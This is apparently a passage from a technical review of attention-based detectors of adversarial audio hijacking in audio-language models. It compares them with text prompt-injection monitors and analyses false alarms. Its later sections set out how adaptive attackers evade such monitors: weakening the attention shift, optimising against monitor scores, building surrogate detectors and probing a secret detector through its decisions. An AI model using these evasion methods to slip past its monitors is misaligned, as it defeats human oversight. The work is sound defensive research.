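As before, Q is the set of response tokens, K is the set of audio tokens, and W_(l,h)(q, k) is the attention weight from q to k. AudioHijack's reward pushes up the average of these values over every layer and head. The detector keeps the heads separate, because a large change in a few heads could disappear in the overall average. It works in four steps:

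1. As the model generates its answer, a program records the attention weights from each new token to the audio and to the user's context, which is the typed or spoken request.
2. For every layer and head, the program subtracts one from the other to get the attention deviation, D(l, h) = W_audio(l, h) − W_context(l, h).
3. Principal component analysis reduces this long list of deviations to a few numbers.
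4. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two groups, decides which side of the boundary the clip falls on.

Qwen2-Audio has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the list would contain 1,024 deviations. For simplicity, this example uses an invented model with two layers of two heads each. Suppose an attacked clip leads to a two-token answer. In layer 1, head 2, the two tokens give the audio 0.50 and 0.70 of their attention, an average of 0.60. If they give the request 0.10 on average, the deviation is 0.50. The remaining attention goes to the system prompt and earlier parts of the answer. The table gives the values for all four heads, for this clip and for a harmless one.

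| Layer and head | Harmless: audio | Harmless: request | Harmless: deviation | Attacked: audio | Attacked: request | Attacked: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

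Principal component analysis looks for the directions along which the clips differ most. With only two clips, there is one such direction, the difference between their deviations: u = (0.10, 0.70, 0.70, 0.10). The heads whose attention changed most have the largest weights. Each clip then gets a score

z = u · (D − D_mean)

where D_mean is the average of the two lists, (−0.35, 0.15, 0.05, 0.00). The harmless clip scores −0.5 and the attacked clip 0.5. The support vector machine puts its boundary where it leaves the widest gap on both sides, which here is at 0. It would flag any new clip with a score above that.

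Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most in the data, without using labels that mark which clips are attacks. If the data contain many attacked clips, the attack may be what varies most. In a real service, where attacks are rare, the largest differences might instead be between kinds of request, such as transcribing speech and naming a song. A developer would therefore have to fit the method to a collection with many attacks before applying it to ordinary traffic.

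### Precision, recall and false alarms

Chen and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 (the share of the detector's flags that are attacks) and a recall of 0.93 (the share of attacks it flags). They don't say which model they used, how many clips they tested or what share of the clips were attacks. They tried the warning prompt and the self-check on Voxtral-Mini, so they may have used that model here too.

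The share of attacks matters because a precision of 0.98 is compatible with very different false positive rates (the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags). Suppose the test set was balanced, with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless clips. The detector caught 930 attacks. If these made up 98% of its flags, it raised 930 / 0.98 = 949 flags in total, of which 19 were false. The false positive rate was then 19 / 1,000, or 1.9%. In general,

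false positive rate = recall · (1 − precision) / precision · (attacks / harmless clips)

Suppose a service receives 10,000 clips, one of which is an attack. The detector has a 93% chance of catching it, but also flags 1.9% of the other 9,999 clips, which gives about 190 false alarms. Only about 1 flag in 200 is an attack, so the precision in use is about 0.5%. Precision drops even though the detector is the same, because harmless clips now vastly outnumber attacks.

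The figure of 190 false alarms depends heavily on the assumption that attacks made up half the test set. If they made up only a tenth, the same precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of 0.2% and about 21 false alarms. If they made up nine tenths, the rate would be 17%, with about 1,700 false alarms. Even with a balanced test set, a precision reported as 0.98 could correspond to anything from about 140 to 240 false alarms because of rounding.

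Under the balanced assumption, attention monitoring is still clearly better than the other detectors Chen and colleagues tried. If 10 of 10,000 clips were attacks, it would catch about 9, more than either the self-check or token masking. It would also raise less than half as many false alarms as the self-check and less than a tenth as many as token masking.

The reported scores may be somewhat too high. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues made 1,000 attempts against each model using only ten altered recordings, one for each target response. If they built the detector's data the same way and the same recordings appeared in both training and testing, the detector may have learned to recognise those recordings.

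The wording of the answers could also have helped the detector, which uses the tokens that the model generates. A hijacked model generates stock sentences such as "I can't help with that", and a short refusal may have an unusual attention pattern even on an unaltered clip. Wording can't explain the whole effect, because the Voxtral-Mini maps all used the attacker's response and attention still shifted. A better test would include harmless clips that lead to genuine refusals, and harmless clips with real room echo, since AudioHijack imitates echo.

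### Attention monitors for text models

Attention monitoring began with text. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that when a document contains an injected instruction, certain attention heads shift their attention from the developer's instruction to the injected one, which they named the distraction effect. The original instruction received less total attention under more successful types of attack.

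Their monitor reads the attention weights at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. It uses only heads that separate normal text from attacks by a wide margin. For each head, Hung and colleagues calculated the attention to the instruction on 30 ordinary sentences and on the same sentences with "Ignore previous instruction and say ..." added. They kept the head if

(μ_normal − k · σ_normal) − (μ_attack + k · σ_attack) > 0

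Here μ is the average attention to the instruction, σ is its standard deviation, and k is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 of its attention on normal text and 0.20 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The result is (0.60 − 0.12) − (0.20 + 0.16) = 0.12, so the head stays. The focus score is the average attention to the instruction over the chosen heads, and the monitor flags a text if this score falls below a threshold.

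On Llama 3, this rule kept roughly 3 of the 1,024 heads (about 0.3%). Using only these heads gave an AUC of 0.986 on one collection of prompts, compared with 0.821 when Hung and colleagues averaged over every head. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to keep the heads separate. Across five models, Attention Tracker's AUC was 0.97 to 1.00 on two collections of short texts, and Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads work for different data and attacks.

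That conclusion did not hold for agents. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) retested the monitor in October 2026 on the same five models and built an alternative, AttnDA, which uses all the heads and learns a weight for each. The table gives the average AUC over the five models. Synthetic training means training only on artificial sentences, as Hung and colleagues did.

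| Test collection | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | AttnDA, trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, short prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject, emails | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent, results from tools | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo, tasks with several steps | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, where agents handle banking and workplace messages, Attention Tracker was barely better than guessing. The inputs are long and structured, and the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped. In the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of the heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention under attack. Attention Tracker discards these heads, but AttnDA can use them. The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples, so its exact figures are uncertain.

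AttnDA closely resembles the audio detector, since both train a linear classifier on one number per head. AttnDA's results depended heavily on its training data. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on other AgentDojo examples, but no more than 0.65 after training on any of the other collections. Chen and colleagues don't report testing the audio detector on a kind of recording or request that it wasn't trained on. A developer who moves it from questions about music to recorded meetings should therefore expect it to lose accuracy until they retrain it.

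Attention transferred better to new collections than activations, which the probes in AEGIS and ARGUS use. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on the last layer's activations for comparison. When they trained and tested on different collections, it had an average AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that attention weights contain less information about particular words, so a classifier has fewer irrelevant details to learn.

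*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a defence that also locates the injected text. For each token of the document, Rennervate collects the attention weights from the first 32 tokens of the model's response, across all layers and heads. A small network uses these weights to predict whether the token belongs to an injected instruction. Rennervate smooths the predictions over neighbouring tokens and flags the document if more than five suspicious tokens appear in a row. It can then delete those tokens and let the model answer the user from the remaining text.

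Zhong and colleagues trained Rennervate on 100,000 examples and tested it on 5,000 injected and 5,000 harmless documents. Across five models, it classified 97.9% to 99.6% of the documents correctly, with a false positive rate of 0.5% to 2.4%. On the same test with Llama 3, Attention Tracker classified 83.2% correctly, with a false positive rate of 14%.

Rennervate also worked against two attacks that use gradients to compute their text, the closest text counterpart to AudioHijack. It classified 92.5% to 100% of the test documents correctly, although it had not been trained on these attacks. Its results were less consistent on kinds of task that were not in its training data, with accuracy ranging from 80% to 100% depending on the model and task. One combination of model and task had a false positive rate of 21.5%.

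Deleting the injected tokens reduced the attack success rate from 61–86% to 0.2% or less. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the reply to an injected quiz question. The user still got an answer, which most jailbreak defences can't offer, but its quality suffered in some tests. When the user had asked for grammar correction and the injection included its own material, an automatic judge preferred the answer over one generated from clean text only 2% to 17% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

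Deleting an injected sentence from a document leaves the rest intact, but AudioHijack spreads its perturbation over fifteen seconds of sound, so deleting the affected tokens from a short voice message would leave the model with nothing to base an answer on. If the attacker altered only one part of a long meeting recording, cutting that part might work, but it would also remove whatever people said during it.

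### Access, memory and timing

A monitor needs access to the model's attention weights, so a company that rents a model from a provider over the internet can't run one itself. Hung and colleagues suggest that providers could share summary figures such as the focus score. Zhong and colleagues suggest running a small open model beside the rented one and using Rennervate on that. The small model can read a written instruction just as the main model does, but it may be little help against AudioHijack, whose perturbations transfer poorly between model families. It might process the altered clip normally and show no shift in attention, while the main model follows the attacker's command.

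Recording attention can also use a lot of memory. Each attention head computes a table of weights with one row and one column for every token, and efficient software avoids storing the full table. Kawasaki and Lee's monitor stored these tables, which raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. A classifier on activations needed 2.2 gigabytes. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the size of each table, and sound takes many tokens. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) reports that spoken passages took 1,125 to 2,250 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 318 as text.

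Most of this memory is avoidable. For Qwen2-Audio at 2,048 tokens, the full tables would contain about 4.3 billion weights (1,024 × 2,048 × 2,048). The detector needs only two running totals for each of the 1,024 heads, one for the audio and one for the request, or 2,048 numbers in all. Software would have to calculate these totals while generating the answer instead of saving the tables. Kawasaki and Lee propose a similar saving for their monitor but have not built it.

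The detector can give a result only after the model has started to answer, because it relies on attention from the generated tokens. Zhong and colleagues tested Rennervate on the model Dolly with different numbers of response tokens. On their main test, accuracy was 80.9% with one token, 93.0% with two, 96.7% with four and 97.6% with eight. A tool call usually takes more than eight tokens to write, so a system could wait for the result before running the tool. A voice assistant that speaks while it generates would have to delay its speech slightly or risk saying the first words the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues don't report how many tokens their detector needs.

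The monitor also has to distinguish the user's tokens from the rest. This is simple when the user types a question and attaches a file. When the user speaks the request in the same recording as the material, software would first have to split the recording by speaker or time to get separate totals to subtract.

### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

Audio-language models normally give little attention to audio. *Pay More Attention To Audio* (2025) found that attention to the audio stayed low in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, while attention to the system prompt and the instruction stayed high. *Listen First, Then Answer* (2026) found the same imbalance even when the model needed the audio to answer the question, as with "What is the spoken text?" This low baseline helps the detector because an attack that raises attention to the audio stands out.

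The normal level differs between models, however. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, when models were given harmless questions about spoken passages, the audio received about 10% of the attention in Qwen3-Omni, 12% in Phi-4-Multimodal and 23% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. These figures come from a single early layer, but they show why a threshold set for one model may not suit another. A developer would need to collect new attacks and retrain the detector for each model, and probably after each major update.

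The kind of request probably matters too. To transcribe a recording, a model must take nearly every word of its answer from the audio, and the typed request "Transcribe this" contributes little once the transcript has begun. In the two-layer example, a harmless transcription might have deviations of (−0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.00). Its score of 0.14 would fall just on the attack side of the boundary, so the detector would flag it.

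There is only indirect evidence that this happens in practice. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) compared how models spread their attention over a recording when transcribing it and when naming the speaker's emotion. It used a measure that ranges from 1, when the first five answer tokens share one pattern of attention, to 5, when each token has its own. The measure was about 4.4 to 4.5 for transcription in models trained to transcribe, and 2.7 and 2.9 for emotion in the two models trained on both tasks. The pattern of attention over the recording therefore changes with the task, but the measure doesn't show how much attention the audio receives in total.

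Chen and colleagues took the requests for their experiments from collections of open-ended questions about speech, sounds and music, and from recordings of people talking to assistants, so their false positive rate may not apply to a service that mainly transcribes. The obvious remedy is to include plenty of harmless transcriptions in training, so that the detector learns to distinguish heads that respond to the task from heads that respond to an attack.

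Methods that increase a model's use of audio could make attacked clips even harder to distinguish from harmless ones. *Pay More Attention To Audio* proposes increasing the attention weights on audio tokens in the middle layers so that answers rely more on the sound. This would shift the attention pattern of every harmless clip towards that of attacked clips, and a developer who adopted it would have to retrain the detector on the modified model.

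### Does attention show what caused the answer?

A detector needs only a reliable difference between harmless and attacked clips, but the cause of that difference matters once an attacker tries to evade detection. The attacker may be able to avoid shifting the model's attention towards the audio if that shift is a side effect, but not if the model needs it to follow a hidden command.

An attention weight measures how much a head draws on a token, which is only part of what determines the token's influence. Each head multiplies the weight by a vector that represents the token's content, and adds up the results:

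output(q) = Σ_k W(q, k) · v(k)

A weight of 0.60 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes at most 0.06 to this sum, while a weight of 0.10 on a vector of length 2 can contribute 0.20. Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract attention regardless of what they contain. *Listen First, Then Answer* found that each system prompt token received over 15 times as much attention as each audio token, although the system prompt did not contain the answers to the questions.

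High attention to the audio also doesn't show that a model's answer reflects what the audio contains. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked Audio Flamingo 3 to describe 495 recordings and compared its answers with reference descriptions. The model gave the audio about as much attention when it named a sound that wasn't there as when it named a real one.

An example from Sun and colleagues also shows that the audio that receives the most attention can still matter to the answer. The model had correctly reported running water, but it had also reported a bleating goat that wasn't there. Sun and colleagues silenced the ten stretches of sound that had received the most attention when the model mentioned the goat, and the new answer included neither the goat nor the water. A defender who cut out the most-attended audio after an alarm could lose real content in the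 same way.

In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) found evidence that attention in some heads does track a model's use of audio. In Qwen2-Audio and a model derived from it, they selected the 20 heads whose attention to the audio best predicted whether the model answered correctly. They then replaced each recording with silence. With the original recordings, a score based on the selected heads had been higher, on average, for questions where silence changed the model's answer than for the others.

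Glazer and colleagues also amplified the recording's effect on activations in the layers containing those heads. This raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 49.2% to 57.3%, compared with a gain of about 2 points when the layers were chosen from random heads. The experiment shows that the selected layers carry useful information about the sound. Because the intervention changed activations rather than attention weights, it does not establish that the weights themselves caused the better answers.

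The evidence is mixed on whether the shift in attention helps hidden commands succeed. AudioHijack succeeds more often when the attacker rewards attention to the audio, which suggests that the shift helps. But the reward changes the whole perturbation, so another effect of that change could be responsible. A more direct test would keep the altered recording, force the attention weights back to their normal values while the model answers, and check whether it still obeys the attacker. Chen and colleagues report no such test, but when they deliberately weakened the shift, the detector missed more attacks.

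## What an attacker who knows about the monitor can do

The monitor's recall of 0.93 comes from AudioHijack's static test. In the adaptive test, the attacker also tried to disturb the model's attention less. The monitor then missed more than four times as many attacks, and the attack still worked almost as often as before.

### A weaker pull on attention

AudioHijack normally optimises a perturbation to draw attention to the audio, up to a target level. For the adaptive test, Chen and colleagues lowered the target, so the optimisation still pulled attention towards the audio, but less strongly.

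| | Ordinary attack | Weaker pull on attention |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of attacks flagged) | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Precision (share of flags that are attacks) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Attack success, judged by behaviour | – | at most 0.10 lower |

For a user, what matters is how often an attack works without raising an alarm. If successful attacks are as likely to be flagged as failed ones, then

undetected success = attack success · (1 − recall)

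Suppose the ordinary attack succeeds 90% of the time, which is close to AudioHijack's average. If 7% of attacks escape detection, about 6% of attempts succeed undetected (0.90 × 0.07 = 0.063). With the weaker pull, 31% escape detection. If the success rate falls by the full 10 points, about 25% of attempts succeed undetected (0.80 × 0.31 = 0.248), and if it doesn't fall at all, 28% do. The weaker pull would match the ordinary attack's 6% even if its success rate were only about 20%.

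The formula assumes that success and detection are independent, but adapting the attack helps the attacker even if they aren't. The monitor misses 7% of ordinary attacks, so at most 7% can be both successful and undetected. Of the adapted attacks, the monitor misses 31% and 20% fail, so at least 11% must be both successful and undetected.

In text models, successful attacks are easier to detect than failed ones. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran 2,000 injected prompts and 1,000 harmless ones on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. A language model judged whether each answer followed the injected instruction. Attention Tracker, the text monitor by Hung and colleagues, separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. For failed attacks, the AUC was 0.691 on Qwen and 0.636 on Gemma.

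If the audio monitor behaves similarly, its recall is higher on successful attacks than overall, so 25% is somewhat too high. But Chen and colleagues don't say which recordings they used to measure recall. If they used only recordings that had hijacked the model, the formula holds without assuming independence.

### What the drop in precision suggests

The missed attacks can't fully explain the fall in precision to 0.90. Suppose again that the test set contained 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless clips, and that the monitor wrongly flagged about 19 of the harmless clips in the static test. Changing the attack doesn't change the harmless clips, so an unchanged detector should still flag the same 19.

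| | Static test | Adaptive test, expected with the same detector | Adaptive test, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 930 | 690 | 690 |
| Harmless clips flagged | 19 | 19 | 77 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The expected precision is 0.97 for any share of attacks, as long as that share was the same in both tests. Rounding allows only a range from about 0.966 to 0.980, so it can't explain the gap either.

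So something other than the attack must have changed. Chen and colleagues may have refitted the detector to the new attacks, moving its boundary closer to the harmless clips. They may instead have used different harmless clips, or only a quarter as many attacks per harmless clip. Refitting seems most likely, because harmless and altered clips overlapped more in the adaptive test, and a new boundary between them would produce more errors on both sides. This is an inference from the reported figures, and nothing in the paper confirms or rules it out.

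If the detector was refitted on the adapted attack, the result is worse for the defender than the recall of 0.69 suggests. That recall would be for a defender who had already collected examples of the attack and trained on them, and a detector trained only on ordinary attacks might catch fewer. The false positive rate would also have risen from 1.9% to 7.7%, assuming a balanced test set. In a service with 10,000 clips and 10 attacks, the monitor would go from catching about 9 attacks with 190 false alarms to catching about 7 with 770. Moving the decision boundary back to reduce false alarms would lower recall below 0.69.

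A more determined attacker could also push recall below the 0.69 that Chen and colleagues measured. They tried one change, at one strength, and their attacker was still pulling attention towards the audio. They adjusted the average attention over all layers and heads, although the detector examines each head separately, and they didn't optimise the perturbation against the detector's own score.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

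Chen and colleagues conclude that the test reveals "an inherent effectiveness-detectability trade-off", in which a stronger pull on attention makes the attack more effective but easier to detect. However, they varied only the strength of that pull, testing one attack at two strengths. This can't establish that the trade-off is inherent, because it doesn't rule out another perturbation that works as well and disturbs attention less.

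Attention to the audio rises during optimisation even without the reward, which is some evidence of a deeper link between the attack and the shift in attention. It's hard to see how a perturbation could make the model discount requests the attacker has never seen without changing the balance of attention.

Gupta and Tembey found a similar pattern. On Qwen, successful attacks had an average Attention Tracker score of 0.81, and failed ones 0.48. Two other detectors, which look for signs that an attack is present, distinguished failed attacks from harmless prompts better than they distinguished successful ones. This may be because models recognise obvious attacks and therefore resist them, whereas attention seems to reflect how much the injected text influences the answer. Gupta and Tembey caution that the successful attacks may also have differed in wording, length or type. The attackers in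 their study rewrote some failed prompts until they worked, but never saw a detector's score, so the results provide little evidence about attacks designed to evade a detector.

An attacker who optimises against many requests could drop the reward for attention and, in Chen and colleagues' tests, lose only 1 to 14 percentage points of success, depending on the misbehaviour. This small loss is evidence against an inherent trade-off.

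An attacker whose ordinary attacks succeed 90% of the time would still succeed at least 76% of the time after adapting them to evade the monitor. Adapting would help the attacker if the monitor's recall on these attacks fell below about 0.92, because at that recall about 6% of attempts would succeed undetected (0.76 × 0.08), roughly the same as for ordinary attacks. So the monitor would have to catch adapted attacks almost as reliably as ordinary ones to make adapting pointless.

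Chen and colleagues don't report the detector's recall on attacks without the reward, though that would be the most useful figure for judging their claim. Recall probably wouldn't drop to zero, because the paper's attention maps of Voxtral-Mini show that such attacks still shifted attention towards the audio.

An attacker who knows the user's request may not face the trade-off, because a perturbation optimised for a single request produced no visible shift in the attention maps.

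An attacker who can't predict what the user will ask probably has to shift the model's attention somewhat to hijack it. But much of the shift that the monitor detects seems unnecessary for the attack, and the attacker loses little by avoiding it.

### A text monitor under direct attack

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, went a step further and let the attacker optimise against the monitor's own scores. BASIS protects text models from injected instructions. For each attention head, it calculates how the attention divides between the developer's instruction and the data:

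ρ = A_instruction / (A_instruction + A_data)

If a head gives the instruction 0.30 of its attention and the data 0.10, ρ is 0.75. If an injected instruction swaps these values, ρ falls to 0.25. One linear classifier uses the ratios from all heads to estimate whether the data contain an injection, and a second estimates whether the model will obey it. BASIS refuses the input only if both scores are high, so the model can still process a document that contains an injection it would ignore.

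In static tests on six models, the first classifier separated injected from harmless text perfectly (AUC 1.000). For the adaptive test, Qin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B on one task, judging whether a text is positive or negative. They tried two search methods against each score and used fixed rules for the task to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

| Attack | Success without the monitor | Successful attacks caught | Undetected success |
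|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 10% | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| Gradient-based search, to lower the obedience score | 90% | 73.3% | 24.0% |
| Evolutionary search, to lower the obedience score | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gradient-based search, to lower the presence score | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Evolutionary search, to lower the presence score | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The rise from 0.6% to 24% exaggerates how much the attacker gained by evading the monitor, because the ordinary attacks rarely worked. If they had succeeded 90% of the time, 5.4% of attempts would have succeeded undetected at the monitor's original recall of 94%. An increase from 5.4% to 24% is close to the estimated rise from 6% to 25% for AudioHijack, but the 24% here is a direct count of undetected successes.

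The match is partly luck. Qin and colleagues made only 50 attacks of each adaptive kind. In the second row, 45 of them succeeded, and the monitor missed 12 of those. With so few cases, the true share of missed attacks could plausibly be from about 16% to 41%.

In the last three rows, the attackers had access to the scores and hijacked the model almost every time, but the monitor caught every success, so access to the scores doesn't guarantee evasion. However, this kind of search is difficult in text because an attacker has to replace whole tokens, and each replacement can change the score unpredictably. A waveform can be changed by tiny amounts, so gradients are a more reliable guide to the effect of each change. An audio monitor may be easier to evade for that reason, but nobody has compared the two.

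### Why a single monitored quantity is exposed

To evade a monitor, an attacker needs a perturbation that produces the wanted answer, hardly changes the sound, and keeps the monitor's score below the alarm threshold. An attacker who can calculate the score can optimise for all three requirements at once. The monitor stops the attack only if no perturbation meets all three, or if the attacker can't find one.

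An attacker usually has many candidate sounds to choose from, because very different inputs can produce the same output. Fifteen seconds of sound contains 240,000 numbers. If the model were linear, keeping all 1,024 attention deviations in Qwen2-Audio exactly at their normal values would impose 1,024 equations and leave 238,976 independent ways to change the sound. The real problem is harder, because the model isn't linear, the changes must stay small and the attack has to work with many requests. However, the detector checks only whether a few summary numbers fall on the normal side of a decision boundary, so individual deviations don't all have to be normal.

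The October 2026 audit of frequency bands also found that many different perturbations can produce an audio jailbreak, since attackers could compute new ones that worked without half of the frequencies. A monitor may likewise detect a feature that attackers' first perturbations happen to have but later ones don't need.

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences in image and text models by adapting their attacks to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors of altered images that they studied. One of these, like the audio monitor, applied principal component analysis and linear support vector machines to a network's internal values. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) attacked monitors that read a language model's activations. They could often reduce the monitors'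 recall from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can also control attention in text models, and used this to break two defences based on fine-tuning, with success rates of up to 70%.

Pandya and colleagues' result supports the argument less directly than the other two. Neither of the defences they attacked monitored attention, and the attack drew attention towards the injected instruction, which is the shift a monitor is designed to detect. The result shows that attackers can steer attention, but not that they can hide the shift from a monitor.

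Attention might be harder to disguise than other internal signals, because the altered audio can't affect the answer unless the model gives it some attention. But a token's influence also depends on the vector that its attention weight multiplies, so an attacker may be able to exert the same influence with less attention.

An attacked clip may also escape detection by resembling any one kind of harmless use. A useful detector must let through transcription requests, for example, which probably draw a lot of attention to the audio. A detector that took the user's request into account could set a stricter limit for questions that need little from the audio, but Chen and colleagues' detector uses only the attention deviations.

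### A secret or random detector

Even if the language model is open, a defender can keep secret the boundary that the detector uses to separate harmless clips from attacks. An attacker then can't calculate the score they need to keep low.

Secrecy wouldn't have helped much in the adaptive test of AudioHijack. The attacker didn't use the boundary and relied only on knowing that the monitor examines attention, which anyone who has read the paper also knows.

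An attacker without access to the monitor can also train a copy of it. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, on images of handwritten digits, the attacker knew the main network but had to train their own copy of the detector on different data. Attacks that fooled the copy also fooled the real detector 84% of the time, or 98% if the attacker accepted changes to the images that were 28% larger. An attacker would be in much the same position against a company that runs an open audio-language model with a private monitor.

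Keeping the type of monitor secret may be more useful than hiding its settings. Bailey and colleagues found that attacks that evaded one monitor often evaded others, but not always. Evading classifiers trained on harmful examples didn't help against detectors that flag anything unusual, and evading monitors that read only the prompt didn't help against those that read the model's state while it generates the answer. The audio monitor also reads the model's state during generation, so it might still catch an attacker who prepared for a monitor that reads only the prompt.

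An attacker can learn about a secret detector from its decisions. In some of Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the attackers saw only the model's and monitor's outputs, without gradients, and still partly evaded every monitor they tried. A service that shows a score, or rejects suspicious clips immediately, lets outsiders test clips against its monitor. The service can make this harder by hiding scores and limiting repeated attempts from one account.

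If a detector behaves randomly, the attacker has to prepare for many versions of it at once. The most resistant of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and flagged images whose outputs varied. Their first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Their redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. On small colour photographs, evading the detector required changes about five times larger than those needed to fool an undefended network, but people still couldn't see them.

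A similar increase would matter more to AudioHijack, which depends on listeners not noticing. A change five times larger has 25 times the power, so the part of AudioHijack's changes not explained by reverberation would go from about 700 to 1,000 times weaker than the recording to only 28 to 40 times weaker. Chen and colleagues tested two conventional methods and describe the distortion from the noisier one as substantial. Its changes were about 10 to 30 times weaker than the recording. This comparison is only an illustration, because the factor of five comes from images and an old type of network, but it suggests that a random monitor could make an attack audible even if it couldn't prevent it.

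An attention monitor could check a different random group of heads for each clip. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and it might reduce accuracy. On Llama 3, Attention Tracker relied on only about 3 of the 1,024 heads. If those three carried all the useful information, a random tenth of the heads would include none of them about 73% of the time. The shift in attention that AudioHijack causes may be spread across more heads, in which case accuracy would fall less. The attacker could respond by optimising over many groups of heads, as AudioHijack already does with many requests.

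### Retraining and the cost to the attacker

A defender who finds an attack that the monitor misses can add it to the training data. Retraining may not require many examples. In Qin and colleagues' tests on text, both classifiers kept an AUC above 0.95 with only 100 training samples. At AudioHijack's rate of about half an hour per perturbation, making 100 new attacks would take roughly 50 hours, which is feasible for a company.

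However, the attacker can then adapt to the retrained monitor. Bailey and colleagues had an attacker and a defender take turns for more than 70 rounds. Each time, the retrained monitor caught all the earlier attacks, but the attacker then found a new one that it missed. Against one type of monitor, the share of successful jailbreaks became erratic and settled at around 50%, so retraining did help the defender somewhat. They note that the attacker might eventually run out of new attacks, but they saw no clear sign of this.

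The attacker in Bailey and colleagues' work could directly change the vectors in the model's input, which AudioHijack's attacker cannot do. When Bailey and colleagues restricted attackers to real text and denied them gradients, the attacks evaded the monitors less completely. Someone who alters a recording falls between these two cases. The waveform allows fine adjustments, but every change has to pass through the acoustic encoder and escape a listener's notice.

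Evading the monitor can also make an attack less effective. When Bailey and colleagues had a model write database queries while hiding the task from a monitor, it still wrote queries but got them wrong more often. Most of AudioHijack's target answers are short fixed sentences, which leave little room for this kind of error. An attack that must read a calendar and then email its contents might fail more often. Chen and colleagues report that success fell by at most 0.10, but they do not give a figure for each kind of misbehaviour.

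An attacker who loses some success by evading the monitor may be able to recover part of it by altering a longer recording, provided the user has a reason to play one. On Voxtral-Mini, the success rate for the hardest kind of misbehaviour was 63% with 7.5 seconds of speech and 75% with 10 seconds.

Alarms also hinder the attacker if the defender acts on them. If an attacker sends many different altered recordings without knowing in advance which will be flagged, the earlier estimates imply about 15 alarms for every undetected success with the ordinary attack (0.93 / 0.063) and about 3 with the adapted attack (0.69 / 0.248). Three alarms might be enough for a company to block an account or warn the user, but only if staff can distinguish them from false alarms.

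An attacker with a good copy of the detector could avoid most of these alarms by testing recordings privately and sending only those that pass. This is the best argument for keeping the detector secret. Without a good copy, the attacker has to test some recordings on the real system, where the defender can see the failures, though evasion is still possible.

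## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

Researchers have used static tests to evaluate most defences for audio-language models. But a real attacker can study a defence before choosing an attack, and so may find one that the tests left out and the defence doesn't stop.

A theorem about ALMGuard, the protective perturbation, depends on ignoring this problem. Jin and colleagues use it to argue that ALMGuard will also work on attacks it wasn't trained on. Write R̂ for the defence's average loss on n training attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R for its average loss on attacks in real use. With probability 1 − α,

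R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

For 150 training attacks and α = 0.05, the last term is 0.11, so the loss in real use would be at most 0.11 higher than in training. But the theorem assumes that the training attacks are a random sample of the attacks in real use. This is no longer true once somebody designs an attack against ALMGuard. When Jin and colleagues designed such an attack, it still worked in about two thirds of attempts. The theorem also applies only to a perturbation fixed in advance, but Jin and colleagues optimised theirs on the training attacks.

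Static tests are still useful for rejecting bad defences cheaply, and for estimating protection against people who copy published attacks.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

The best evidence of how much static tests can mislead comes from text models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three of the defences add text to the prompt, three retrain the model, four are separate detectors, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

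Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose attacks that score well. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. All four repeatedly proposed an attack, tried it on the defended system and kept what worked best for the next attempt.

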